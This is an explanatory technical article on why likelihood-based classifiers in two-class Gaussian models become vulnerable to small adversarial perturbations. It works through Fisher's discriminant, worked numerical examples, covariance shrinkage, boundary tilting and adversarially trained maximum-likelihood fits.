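# Gaussian models of adversarial vulnerability: how likelihood classifiers come to rely on low-variance directions

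## Two Gaussian classes and a bounded perturbation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and it labelled 95% of unseen pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.0% when an attacker could move each picture a distance of 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

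Researchers have offered many explanations for adversarial vulnerability, from overfitting to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. One starts from a toy problem with two classes, where the inputs of each class form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud. The most accurate possible classifier for this problem has a known formula, which puts heavy weight on directions in which the data hardly vary. A small push along such a direction can therefore change the predicted class. The toy problem leaves out almost everything that makes photographs and neural networks complicated, so how far the explanation applies to them is an empirical question.

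### The data

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and an input x, a list of d numbers. Given the label, the input follows a normal distribution:

x | y ~ N(yμ, Σ)

One class is therefore centred on +μ and the other on −μ. This symmetry loses no generality, since one can always subtract the midpoint between the two means. The direction of μ is the class-mean direction. The covariance matrix Σ describes the spread of the inputs within a class. Assuming that both classes share the same Σ is a real restriction, and it makes the best boundary between them flat.

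To picture Σ in two dimensions, suppose x holds the length and width of a leaf, and the classes are two species. Variance measures how far one coordinate scatters around its mean. Covariance measures whether two coordinates rise and fall together, as they do here, since long leaves tend to be wide. Σ is the table with the two variances on its diagonal and the covariance off it. On a plot, the leaves of one species form a tilted ellipse, long in the direction of increasing overall size and thin across it. The eigenvectors of Σ point along the axes of this ellipse, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its axis. In symbols, Σu = λu for an eigenvector u, and the variance along any direction u of length one is uᵀΣu. The second species forms an ellipse of the same size and tilt elsewhere on the plot.

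If the ellipses were circles, the covariance would be isotropic, meaning the same in every direction; otherwise it is anisotropic. The thin axis is a low-variance direction because leaves of the same species hardly differ along it. A slight difference between the species along this axis can therefore separate them better than a much larger difference along the long axis, where the two clouds overlap.

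### The most accurate classifier

Given an input x, the natural guess is the class under which x is more probable. The density of a Gaussian with mean m is a constant times exp(−½(x−m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x−m)), and the constant is the same for both classes. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities gives

log p₊(x)/p₋(x) = −½(x−μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x−μ) + ½(x+μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x+μ) = 2μᵀΣ⁻¹x

because the quadratic terms in x cancel. The ratio favours class +1 when this number is positive, so the guess is

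sign(xᵀΣ⁻¹μ)

This is the likelihood rule, which statisticians call Fisher's linear discriminant. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results, and classifies by the sign of the sum. The weight vector is w = Σ⁻¹μ.

Two of the papers misprint the rule. Ilyas and colleagues write it as the label that maximises ℓ, although their ℓ is the negative log-likelihood and should be minimised. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, at one point give it as sign(μᵀx), which agrees with the formula above only if μ is an eigenvector of Σ, as it always is when Σ is isotropic. This second slip matters because the vulnerability comes from the difference between weighting by μ and weighting by Σ⁻¹μ.

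How accurate is the rule? An answer is right when y·xᵀΣ⁻¹μ is positive. This quantity is itself normally distributed, with mean μᵀΣ⁻¹μ and, as it happens, a variance of exactly the same size. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the accuracy,

Φ(√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ))

where Φ is the normal distribution function: Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. An argument of 1 means 84% accuracy, 2 means 97.7% and 3 means 99.9%.

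No classifier can have a lower error rate than the likelihood rule. This is an old result, and *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives a short proof. At every point x, a classifier has to name one class, and it is wrong whenever the example came from the other. Its error at x is therefore at least the smaller of the two class densities there, multiplied by one half because each label has probability one half. The likelihood rule achieves this minimum at every point. A neural network with unlimited data could at best match it, so any weakness the rule has under attack is not caused by bad training.

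The eigenvectors show where the weight goes. Write μ as a sum of components m₁, m₂, … along the eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of Σ, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …. The matrix Σ⁻¹ has the same eigenvectors and divides each component by its eigenvalue, so

w = Σᵢ (mᵢ/λᵢ) uᵢ and μᵀΣ⁻¹μ = Σᵢ mᵢ²/λᵢ

Here Σᵢ denotes a sum over i. Halving the gap between the means along a direction halves that direction's weight, while halving the standard deviation along it quadruples the weight.

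The Mahalanobis distance between two points a and b, √((a−b)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a−b)), measures length in units of the data's own spread. A step of length ε along uᵢ has Mahalanobis length ε/√λᵢ, which is large when λᵢ is tiny. The two class means are 2√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ) apart by this measure. Dan and colleagues call this distance the signal-to-noise ratio of the problem, and it determines how hard the problem is when there is no adversary.

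### The adversary

Now let an adversary, who knows the classifier and the true label, add a perturbation δ to the input before the classifier receives it. The only limit is a budget ε on the size of δ, and "size" needs a norm. Two are common. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, so that on an image an ℓ∞ budget lets the adversary alter every pixel by up to ε at once. A change of ε to all d coordinates has Euclidean length ε√d, so budgets in the two norms are not comparable number for number. (Kumano writes the ℓ2 budget itself as ε√d. The ε of that paper is therefore smaller by a factor of √d than the ε of the definition above.)

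Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Standard accuracy is the case ε = 0.

For a linear classifier sign(wᵀx) the worst perturbation is easy to find. The adversary wants to lower y·wᵀ(x+δ), which equals y·wᵀx + y·wᵀδ. Only the second term depends on δ. The most by which a perturbation of size one can lower it is the dual norm of w:

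‖w‖∗ = the largest value of wᵀδ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1

Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker's best perturbation is parallel to w, and the dual norm is again the ℓ2 norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best perturbation moves every coordinate by the full amount, in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The dual norm is then the ℓ1 norm, |w₁| + … + |w_d|, which can be large even when the ℓ2 norm of w is small, because many small weights add up.

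With budget ε the adversary can thus lower the score by ε‖w‖∗, and the answer survives if y·wᵀx exceeds that amount. Since y·wᵀx is normal with mean wᵀμ and variance wᵀΣw, the robust accuracy of w is

Φ( (wᵀμ − ε‖w‖∗) / √(wᵀΣw) )

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derive this for any norm, and for any closed, convex, symmetric set of allowed perturbations that contains all sufficiently small ones. Multiplying w by a positive constant does not change the result. The worst perturbation does not depend on x, so the adversary does as well with one fixed perturbation for each class as with one tailored to each input.

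This expression shows most of what goes wrong for the likelihood rule. Weight on a low-variance direction adds little to the denominator, which is the only penalty on weight when ε = 0. The added penalty ε‖w‖∗ measures weight in the dual of the adversary's norm and does not depend on Σ. Low variance along a direction therefore makes it no harder for the adversary to push inputs that way.

The robust accuracy of the likelihood rule, w = Σ⁻¹μ, drops to one half when ε reaches μᵀΣ⁻¹μ/‖Σ⁻¹μ‖∗, the distance in the adversary's norm from a class mean to the decision boundary. This distance is at most ‖μ‖ and can be far smaller. At a budget of ‖μ‖, no classifier has robust accuracy above one half, because the adversary can shift both class means to the origin and make the classes identical.

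The isotropic case with an ℓ2 budget has no such gap. If Σ = σ²I, the likelihood rule reduces to sign(xᵀμ) and its robust accuracy is Φ((‖μ‖₂ − ε)/σ). No other linear classifier does better at any budget, because wᵀμ is at most ‖w‖₂‖μ‖₂, so the same weights maximize both standard and robust accuracy.

When the perturbation is bounded in the ℓ∞ norm instead, the Mahalanobis distance alone is a poor guide to robustness, even if the covariance is spherical. Dan and colleagues compare two problems with Σ = I and a budget of 6/√d per coordinate. In the first, every coordinate of μ is 6/√d. In the second, the first coordinate is 6 and the rest are zero. Both mean vectors have Euclidean length 6, so the two problems have the same Mahalanobis distance and nearly perfect standard accuracy. In the first problem, the adversary can cancel μ completely, so no classifier has robust accuracy better than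 chance. In the second, a classifier that uses only the first coordinate has robust accuracy Φ(6 − 6/√d), which is close to 100% when d is large.

### Adversarial training and non-robust features

Ordinary training picks the parameters θ of a classifier to minimise its average loss on the training data. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst perturbed version of the data:

minimise over θ the average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ; x+δ, y)

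*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) focused on this nested problem. In practice, one alternates between searching for a perturbation that raises the loss on the current examples, usually with a few gradient steps on the input, and adjusting θ to lower the loss on the perturbed examples. This takes more computing time than ordinary training and lowers standard accuracy somewhat. Ilyas and colleagues used this method to train a CIFAR-10 network that reached 91% standard accuracy, a few points below the ordinary network, and 71% accuracy at the perturbation budget that had reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero.

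The same paper gives the usual definition of a non-robust feature. A feature is any function f from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning f correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when the adversary chooses the worst allowed δ for each input. A useful feature is non-robust if that worst-case average is negative, so allowed perturbations can reverse the correlation.

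In the Gaussian model, we can check this one direction at a time. Let the feature be the coordinate of x along an eigenvector uᵢ, with mean component mᵢ > 0. Before scaling, its average agreement with the label is mᵢ, and an ℓ2 adversary can lower that by ε, so the feature is non-robust exactly when ε > mᵢ. This condition does not depend on the variance λᵢ. The direction's contribution to accuracy is mᵢ²/λᵢ, which grows without limit as λᵢ shrinks, so a non-robust feature can be arbitrarily predictive.

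Ilyas and colleagues admit that the definition of a useful, non-robust feature is somewhat looser than the intuition behind it. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can also meet the definition.

### Where the model came from

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, introduced Gaussian classes to the study of robustness to measure how many training examples a robust classifier needs. Their classes have equal variance in every direction, the mean vector has length √d, and the adversary has an ℓ∞ budget. They choose the noise level so that a single training example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. Learning a robust classifier for a fixed small budget takes about √d times as many examples, up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the learning algorithm.

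Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, study the case of unlimited data. In their partly Gaussian model, one coordinate equals the label y with probability p, say 95%, and otherwise equals −y. The other d coordinates are Gaussian with variance one and a tiny mean ηy. Averaging those d coordinates gives a classifier with accuracy Φ(η√d), which is above 99% when η = 3/√d. An ℓ∞ adversary with budget 2η reverses the sign of all d means, so by the formula above the robust accuracy of this classifier is Φ(−3), about 0.1%. They also prove that when p is 95%, any classifier with at least 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy against this adversary.

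The Gaussian coordinates in both papers are isotropic, and the vulnerability comes from the ℓ∞ norm, which lets the adversary make many small changes at once. Ilyas and colleagues let the covariance be anisotropic, which makes the accurate rule fragile under ℓ2 perturbations too. They describe the vulnerability as a misalignment between the Mahalanobis distance, which determines the classifier, and the ℓ2 distance, which limits the adversary, and they prove theorems about how robust training changes the learned covariance. In the same year, Bhagoji and colleagues also allowed any shared covariance Σ and independently traced non-robust features to a mismatch between the adversary's norm and the norm intrinsic to the data.

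## Fisher's linear discriminant on two features

The likelihood rule began as a tool for telling flowers apart. Fisher (1936), in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*, had four measurements of each of 150 irises and looked for the weighted sum that best separates two species. His criterion was the difference between the species means divided by the standard deviation within a species. In the notation of the Gaussian model, this means choosing w to maximise

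wᵀμ / √(wᵀΣw)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this ratio is at most √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ), and weights proportional to Σ⁻¹μ attain this maximum. The derivation does not require a Gaussian assumption. Fisher assumed normality only later, to calculate an error rate and to test a genetic hypothesis about the irises (Mardia, 2023, *Fisher’s Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*).

### A noisy feature and a precise one

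Take two uncorrelated features with mean vector μ = (1, 0.2) and variances 1 and 0.01. The class means differ by 2 in the first feature, which is 2 standard deviations, and by only 0.4 in the second, which is 4 standard deviations.

Dividing each mean by its variance gives the weights of the likelihood rule:

w = (1/1, 0.2/0.01) = (1, 20)

The rule relies heavily on the second feature because that feature separates the classes better. Alone, the first feature gives an accuracy of Φ(1) = 84.1% and the second gives Φ(2) = 97.7%. Together they give μᵀΣ⁻¹μ = 1 + 4 = 5, for an accuracy of Φ(√5) = 98.7%. The weight vector points almost straight along the second axis, at an angle of 75.8° to μ, which points mostly along the first.

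Suppose an adversary can move each input a Euclidean distance of 0.25, about an eighth of the distance between the class means. The score y·wᵀx has mean 5, and the adversary can lower it by up to 0.25 × √401 ≈ 5.006. Robust accuracy is therefore 49.9%, about chance level. For an input of class +1, the worst perturbation is (−0.012, −0.250), which moves the first feature by about 1% of its standard deviation and the second by 2.5 standard deviations.

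A classifier that uses μ itself as its weight vector has a standard accuracy of 85.1% and a robust accuracy of 78.4%. The attack lowers its accuracy by less than 7 points, compared with almost 49 for the likelihood rule. But at a smaller budget of 0.1, the likelihood rule has the higher robust accuracy, 91.0% compared with 82.6% for the classifier that uses μ, and it stays ahead until the budget reaches about 0.15.

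### Two correlated features

When features are correlated, the low-variance direction need not be a feature at all. Let both features have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.95, and let μ = (1, 0.8). Each feature is useful on its own, with accuracies of 84.1% and 78.8%. The likelihood rule is

w = (1/0.0975) × (1 − 0.95 × 0.8, 0.8 − 0.95 × 1) = (2.46, −1.54)

The second feature gets a negative weight, even though a high value is evidence for class +1. This happens because the two features share most of their noise. If x₂ is high, the shared noise is probably high too, so x₁ probably overstates the evidence for class +1. Subtracting some of x₂ corrects for this. With unit variances and correlation ρ, the second weight is negative whenever μ₂ is less than ρμ₁, which is 0.95 here.

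The eigenvectors of Σ are the sum and the difference of the two features, each divided by √2. The variance is 1.95 along the sum and 0.05 along the difference, and the means are 1.27 and 0.14. The discriminant's weights are 0.65 on the sum and 2.83 on the difference, so the difference gets more than four times the weight even though its mean is about a ninth as large.

Fisher's discriminant has a standard accuracy of 86.6%, compared with 82.2% for classifying along μ. With a Euclidean perturbation budget of 0.3, its robust accuracy is 62.7%, compared with 76.0% along μ. The worst perturbation for class +1 is (−0.25, +0.16). It raises the second feature, so anyone judging by that feature alone would become more confident of the correct class.

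Fisher's iris data show the same reversal of sign. Across the three species, mean sepal length rises from 5.0 to 5.9 to 6.6 cm, and mean petal length, in the same order, from 1.5 to 4.3 to 5.6 cm. Yet the two lengths have opposite signs in the weighted sum that best separates the species. Mardia gives a weight of 0.83 for sepal length and −2.20 for petal length. Using that sum alone misclassifies only 2 of the 150 flowers.

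*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) studies an extreme version of the correlated case, in which the second feature has the same distribution in both classes. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. If x₁ is the label plus noise and x₂ is exactly that noise, then x₁ − x₂ recovers the label without error, although x₂ alone does not help predict it. With correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the best weights are proportional to (1, −c·s₁/s₂). Methods that explain a classifier by its weights therefore mark x₂ as important even though it has no relation to the label. Multiplying the weights by Σ cancels the inverse covariance and recovers μ, a correction that Wilming and colleagues take from earlier work by Haufe and others.

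The suppressor example shows that low variance makes the likelihood rule put weight on a direction, but this leaves the rule vulnerable only if the mean along that direction is also small. With the same covariance as before (correlation 0.95) and μ = (1, 0), the rule puts 39 times as much weight on the difference as on the sum. Its standard accuracy is 99.9%, and its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 is 97.0%. Classifying along μ gives 84.1% and 75.8%. The likelihood rule is far more robust here, even though it relies almost entirely on the low-variance direction, because the mean along that direction is now 0.71, more than twice the budget. Before, it was 0.14, less than half the budget.

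### Many weak directions

In general, an eigenvector of Σ with mean m and standard deviation s gets weight m/s² and adds (m/s)² to the squared separation μᵀΣ⁻¹μ. A shift of length m along it removes its class difference. For the precise feature in the first example, the weight is 20, the contribution to the squared separation is 4, and the shift length is 0.2.

We can now replace that feature with a hundred independent ones, each with mean 0.02 and standard deviation 0.1. Each alone gives an accuracy of only Φ(0.2) = 57.9%, but it adds 0.04 to the squared separation, so together they add 4, the same as the single feature did. Standard accuracy is therefore still 98.7%. Each of the hundred features has weight 2, so the Euclidean length of w is still √401, and robust accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 0.25 is still 49.9%. The results match because splitting the feature only rotates the axes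 and adds directions that carry no information about the class.

However, the split makes the classifier much more vulnerable to an ℓ∞ adversary. It raises the sum of the absolute weights from 21 to 201, so the per-coordinate budget needed to reduce robust accuracy to one half falls from 0.238 to 0.025.

More generally, k independent directions with the same m and s have a combined separation of √k·m/s. Suppose this must equal a target t, say 3 for 99.9% accuracy. Erasing the signal in all k directions then takes a Euclidean shift of √k·m = ts, which doesn't depend on k, but a shift of only ts/√k in each coordinate. The pooled directions are therefore fragile to a Euclidean adversary only if s is small, whereas a large k is enough to make them fragile to an ℓ∞ adversary, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

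Tsipras and colleagues looked for this pooling in MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digit images. An ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while a robust one ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding each further batch of weakly correlated pixels raised accuracy and lowered robustness.

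The independence of the noise matters because coordinates that repeat the same information add nothing to the separation. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found that high dimension by itself did not make a linear classifier more fragile. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, with a little added noise. The classifier had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Fooling it on 99% of the test digits took a perturbation of Euclidean length 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, which is about the same change per pixel.

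### Estimating the covariance from few examples

In practice μ and Σ are unknown, so the usual approach is to plug estimates into the formula. Friedman (1988), in *Regularized Discriminant Analysis*, explains why this exaggerates the low-variance directions. The largest eigenvalues of a sample covariance matrix are biased upward and the smallest are biased downward. The score divides by these eigenvalues, so the errors in the smallest ones dominate it.

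Along any direction fixed in advance, the sample variance is correct on average. The smallest sample eigenvalue is biased downward because it is the variance along whichever direction varies least in the sample, and that is usually a direction where the sample variance is below the true variance. If there are more features than examples, some sample eigenvalues are exactly zero and the sample covariance matrix has no inverse.

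A 1967 theorem of Marchenko and Pastur gives the size of the effect, and *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* builds on it to analyse discriminant analysis. If every true variance is 1 and the ratio of features to examples is γ₀ < 1, the sample eigenvalues spread out between roughly (1 − √γ₀)² and (1 + √γ₀)². With 100 features and 200 examples, they range from about 0.09 to 2.9. The plug-in rule then inflates the weight on some directions more than elevenfold, although the true variance is the same in every direction.

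Errors in the estimated mean cause a further problem, even when Σ is known exactly. If a direction is useless, with true mean zero and standard deviation s, its mean estimated from n examples is typically off by s/√n, which gives the direction a weight of about 1/(s√n). This weight grows without limit as s shrinks, but the direction contributes only 1/n to the variance of the score, whatever s is, so the error barely affects ordinary test accuracy.

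If we add such a feature, with s = 0.001, to the first example and estimate its mean from 100 examples, it typically gets a weight of about 100, five times that of the precise feature. Standard accuracy stays at 98.7%, but the Euclidean budget that reduces robust accuracy to one half drops from 0.25 to 0.05.

Statisticians had a remedy long before anyone worried about adversarial examples. Stein proposed in 1975 to correct the eigenvalues of the sample covariance and keep its eigenvectors, a line of work that *Stable Estimation of a Covariance Matrix Guided by Nuclear Norm Penalties* (2013) continues. Friedman, whose paper appeared in a journal in 1989, chose the correction to reduce classification error directly. When the classes share a covariance, his estimate is

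(1 − γ)Σ̂ + γ·v·I

where Σ̂ is the sample covariance, v is the average of its eigenvalues and γ lies between 0 and 1. Small eigenvalues go up and large ones come down. At γ = 0 this is Fisher's rule, and at γ = 1 it assigns each input to the class with the nearer mean, which amounts to classifying along μ. Friedman picked γ by cross-validation: leave out one training example at a time, classify it with a rule fitted to the rest, and keep the γ with the fewest errors.

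Applied to the true covariance of the first example, shrinkage gives:

| Rule | Weights, with the first set to 1 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood rule (γ = 0) | (1, 20) | 98.7% | 49.9% |
| γ = 0.01 | (1, 13.3) | 98.6% | 57.7% |
| γ = 0.1 | (1, 3.2) | 94.1% | 77.8% |
| γ = 0.5 | (1, 0.58) | 86.8% | 79.6% |
| Along μ (γ = 1) | (1, 0.2) | 85.1% | 78.4% |

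A modest amount of shrinkage recovers most of the lost robustness because it adds a multiple of I to Σ, and Kumano proves that the best weights under a Euclidean attack come from the same kind of change. The attack budget determines how much to add for those weights, whereas cross-validation sets the amount of shrinkage using only errors on unperturbed data.

Friedman's simulations suggest that this difference matters. He drew 40 training examples from three Gaussian classes with a common covariance whose largest eigenvalue was 100 times its smallest, the same ratio as in the example above. With 20 features and class means that differed mainly in high-variance directions, his method cut the error rate from 24% to 14%, and cross-validation chose an average γ of 0.70. When the means differed mainly in low-variance directions, the error rate rose slightly, from 24% to 27%, and the average γ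 was only 0.19. So cross-validation suppresses low-variance directions that are mostly noise and tends to shrink predictive ones less. The low-variance direction in the first example is predictive, and a statistician with plenty of data would hardly shrink it.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin were the first researchers discussed here to attribute adversarial examples to low-variance directions, three years before Ilyas and colleagues. In their picture, real images occupy a thin sheet in the space of all possible images. A boundary can separate the classes well within the sheet and still be tilted so far that it lies close to the sheet. A small step off the sheet then crosses the boundary.

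For linear classifiers, they measure the lean by the angle between w and μ. If the boundary passes through the midpoint between the class means, its distance from either mean is ‖μ‖₂ times the cosine of this angle. In the first example, this distance is 1.02 × cos 75.8° = 0.25, which is also the budget at which robust accuracy falls to one half.

They then ask how many predictions change when one tilts the boundary along a low-variance direction. For centred Gaussian data, with r the ratio of the standard deviation along that direction to the standard deviation along the untilted weight vector, tilting from angle θ₁ to θ₂ changes a share

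(1/π)·[arctan(r·tan θ₂) − arctan(r·tan θ₁)]

of the predictions. With variances of 1 and one millionth, a tilt from 9° to 81° changes 0.2% of them. The direction need not carry any information about the label. This goes beyond the argument from Σ⁻¹μ, in which a direction receives weight because it helps.

Tanay and Griffin distinguish tilt that improves accuracy from tilt that does not. All of the 75.8° tilt in the first example improves accuracy, since any linear classifier with a smaller angle is less accurate. The spurious third feature increases the angle to about 87° without improving accuracy, and they would attribute that increase to overfitting.

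To see which kind occurs in practice, they trained support vector machines on the MNIST 3s and 7s. A linear support vector machine fits a boundary with a wide margin between the classes, and a regularisation setting controls how strongly it penalises long weight vectors. They tried seven settings. The angle to μ was about 4° under the strongest penalty and about 83° under the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting. As the penalty weakened further, training error approached zero, test error rose, and low-variance directions began to dominate the weights.

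At the best setting, the weight on each group of directions was roughly proportional to its standard deviation. If the classes differed by similar amounts in every direction, the weights m/s² would instead be largest where s is smallest. Either the class difference in these images shrinks very quickly as the variance falls, or the training set is too small for the classifier to use the difference that remains. In both cases, the extreme tilt toward low-variance directions on this task came from overfitting, and the classifier performed best without it.

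The penalty only helps if it applies to the original pixels. Whitening, a common preprocessing step, rescales the data to have variance 1 in every direction. A penalty on the squared length of the weights then becomes a penalty on wᵀΣw in terms of the original pixels, so weight on a low-variance direction adds almost nothing to it. Tanay and Griffin found a test error of 1.5% after whitening, slightly lower than without it, and an angle of 90° to two decimal places. Perturbations of length around 10⁻¹⁸ changed the classifier's answer. That length is partly an artifact of rounding errors, which had left a trace of variance in directions that should have had none.

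The angle to μ is a flawed measure of vulnerability because it gives the distance from the class mean to the boundary but does not account for how widely the inputs scatter around that mean. Tanay and Griffin treat classification along μ, where the angle is zero, as the least vulnerable option. In the suppressor example, however, the likelihood rule is at 43.5° to μ and classifies 97.0% of inputs correctly at a budget of 0.3, against 75.8% for classification along μ.

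Their boldest suggestion is that deep networks suffer from the overfitting kind of tilt, in some non-linear form. An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that this is not a complete explanation. They perturbed training images slightly so that an ordinary network assigned them to a new class, relabelled them with that class, and trained a second network on the result. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the second network did well on unmodified test images with correct labels. Directions that merely overfit the first training set should not have helped with new images. Ilyas and colleagues allow that other causes may operate alongside predictive features. They cite boundary tilting and Nakkiran's construction of adversarial examples from which a second network learns nothing useful.

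## Maximum likelihood trained against an adversary

In the theoretical part of their paper, Ilyas and colleagues let an adversary attack the Gaussian model during training. Their learner fits a mean and a covariance by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable, and then classifies with the likelihood rule. With unlimited clean data, it recovers the true μ and Σ, so its classifier is Fisher's discriminant.

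The loss is the negative log-likelihood of an input given its class. For class +1 it is

ℓ(x; μ, Σ) = ½(x−μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x−μ) + ½ log det Σ + constant

and for class −1 the mean is −μ. The first term is half the squared Mahalanobis distance from the input to its own class mean. The second term grows with the spread of the fitted Gaussian, and without it the learner could shrink the first term at no cost by inflating Σ. The adversary sees the input and its class and adds a perturbation δ of Euclidean length ε that makes ℓ as large as possible.

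### The adversary's best move

Write v = x − μ for the input's deviation from its class mean. The adversary maximises ½(v+δ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(v+δ) over all δ of length ε. At the maximum, the gradient of this expression must be parallel to δ, because otherwise the adversary could gain by turning δ without lengthening it. Calling the constant of proportionality λ,

Σ⁻¹(v + δ) = λδ, and therefore δ = (λΣ − I)⁻¹(x − μ)

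Below, λ denotes this multiplier and s² the variance along an eigenvector of Σ. Along that eigenvector, the adversary adds the input's deviation from its class mean, divided by λs² − 1. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, derive the same perturbation and add the condition that λs² must be at least 1 in every direction. The adversary therefore always pushes an input further from its class mean, and it increases the deviation by the largest factor where the variance is smallest. A larger budget corresponds to a smaller λ.

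In the running example, the mean is (1, 0.2) and the variances are 1 and 0.01. With λ = 200, the adversary increases the deviation in the noisy feature by 1/199, or about half a percent. In the precise feature, λs² − 1 equals 1, so the deviation doubles. An input exactly at the class mean has no deviation to increase, and Pope and colleagues show that the adversary's best perturbation there is entirely along the direction of least variance.

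### The excess loss

Theorem 1 of Ilyas and colleagues quantifies how much this adversary raises the loss of the ordinary, non-robust fit. To simplify the calculation, they replace the fixed budget with a penalty on the perturbation. The theorem has the adversary maximise ℓ(x+δ) − C‖δ‖₂, which has no maximum because ℓ grows quadratically with δ and the penalty grows only linearly. Their proof uses the perturbation δ = (CΣ − I)⁻¹v, which is optimal for the squared penalty (C/2)‖δ‖₂². C must also exceed one over the smallest variance, or the loss is infinite.

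The move turns the deviation v into (I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)v. Averaging the squared Mahalanobis length over v ~ N(0, Σ), and subtracting its average before the attack, which is d, gives the theorem's formula for the excess loss:

tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d

Here tr is the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues. The derivation drops the factor ½ in front of the quadratic term, so the true excess is half of this. The omission doesn't affect comparisons between covariances.

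Each direction contributes its own term to the trace, u²/(u−1)² with u = Cs². This term is close to 1 for a large variance and grows without limit as s² falls towards 1/C. Its second derivative, (4u+2)/(u−1)⁴, is positive for u > 1, so the term is convex in the variance. The average of a convex function's values is never below its value at the average, so replacing all the variances by their average keeps the total variance the same and cannot increase the excess loss. At a fixed total variance, the excess loss is therefore least when Σ is isotropic. Ilyas and colleagues reach the same conclusion by finding the one point where all the derivatives are equal.

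In the running example with C = 200, the noisy feature adds 0.01 to the excess and the precise one adds 3, for a total of 3.01. If both features instead had variance 0.505, the total variance would be the same, but the excess would be 0.04.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability arises exactly as a misalignment between the Mahalanobis and ℓ2 distances. This goes a little beyond the theorem, which compares only covariances with the same total variance. If both features had variance 0.01, the covariance would be isotropic and the Mahalanobis distance would be ten times the ℓ2 distance. The two metrics would rank all perturbations identically, yet the excess loss would be 6, twice that of the anisotropic example. So the excess loss depends on how small the variances are as well as how unequal they are.

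The account does pass a different check, in which we align the metrics by limiting the Mahalanobis length of δ, measured with the true Σ. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021), which also considers other norms, takes this approach for data whose features differ in spread or are correlated, on the grounds that such perturbations keep Gaussian inputs plausible. Under this limit, the adversary stretches the deviation by the same factor in every direction, so the learner fits a multiple of Σ and the classifier does not change. In the formula for robust accuracy, the dual norm of w becomes √(wᵀΣw), the accuracy of the likelihood rule becomes Φ(√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ) − ε), and no other linear classifier does better at any budget.

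### What the learner fits under attack

In Theorem 2, the learner chooses its mean and covariance to minimise the expected loss under the worst-case attack. If each input gets its own perturbation of length ε, the multiplier λ differs from input to input and the problem has no neat solution. Ilyas and colleagues therefore have the adversary choose a single matrix M, diagonal in the eigenvectors of Σ, and move every input by M(x − μ). The squared length of these moves must equal ε² on average.

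The best M has the same form as before, (λΣᵣ − I)⁻¹, where Σᵣ is the covariance the learner has chosen, but the same λ now applies to all inputs. To find the learner's best response, Ilyas and colleagues use Danskin's theorem, which lets them differentiate the worst-case loss, a maximum over the adversary's moves, while holding the adversary's best move fixed. The learner's problem must also be convex for a zero derivative to guarantee a minimum. The Gaussian loss is not convex in μ and Σ, but it is convex in Σ⁻¹ and Σ⁻¹μ, so they switch to those variables.

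With M held fixed, the rest is ordinary maximum likelihood on the perturbed data. Since the adversary pushes inputs away from the mean equally on all sides, the perturbed data still have mean μ, and the learner keeps it. Their covariance is (I + M)²Σ, and the learner fits that. Along one eigenvector, with true variance s² and learned variance r, the condition is

r = s²·(λr/(λr − 1))², or r² − (s² + 2/λ)r + 1/λ² = 0

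The two roots multiply to 1/λ², so one lies above 1/λ and the other below. Only the larger satisfies the condition λr > 1 that makes M the adversary's maximum. In matrix form, the robustly learned covariance is

Σᵣ = Σ/2 + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + Σ²/4)

Every learned variance exceeds the true one. A large variance increases by about 2/λ, a small relative change, while a direction with zero variance gets a learned variance of 1/λ. Because the learned variance is never below 1/λ, a direction with mean m gets a weight of at most λm, however small its true variance.

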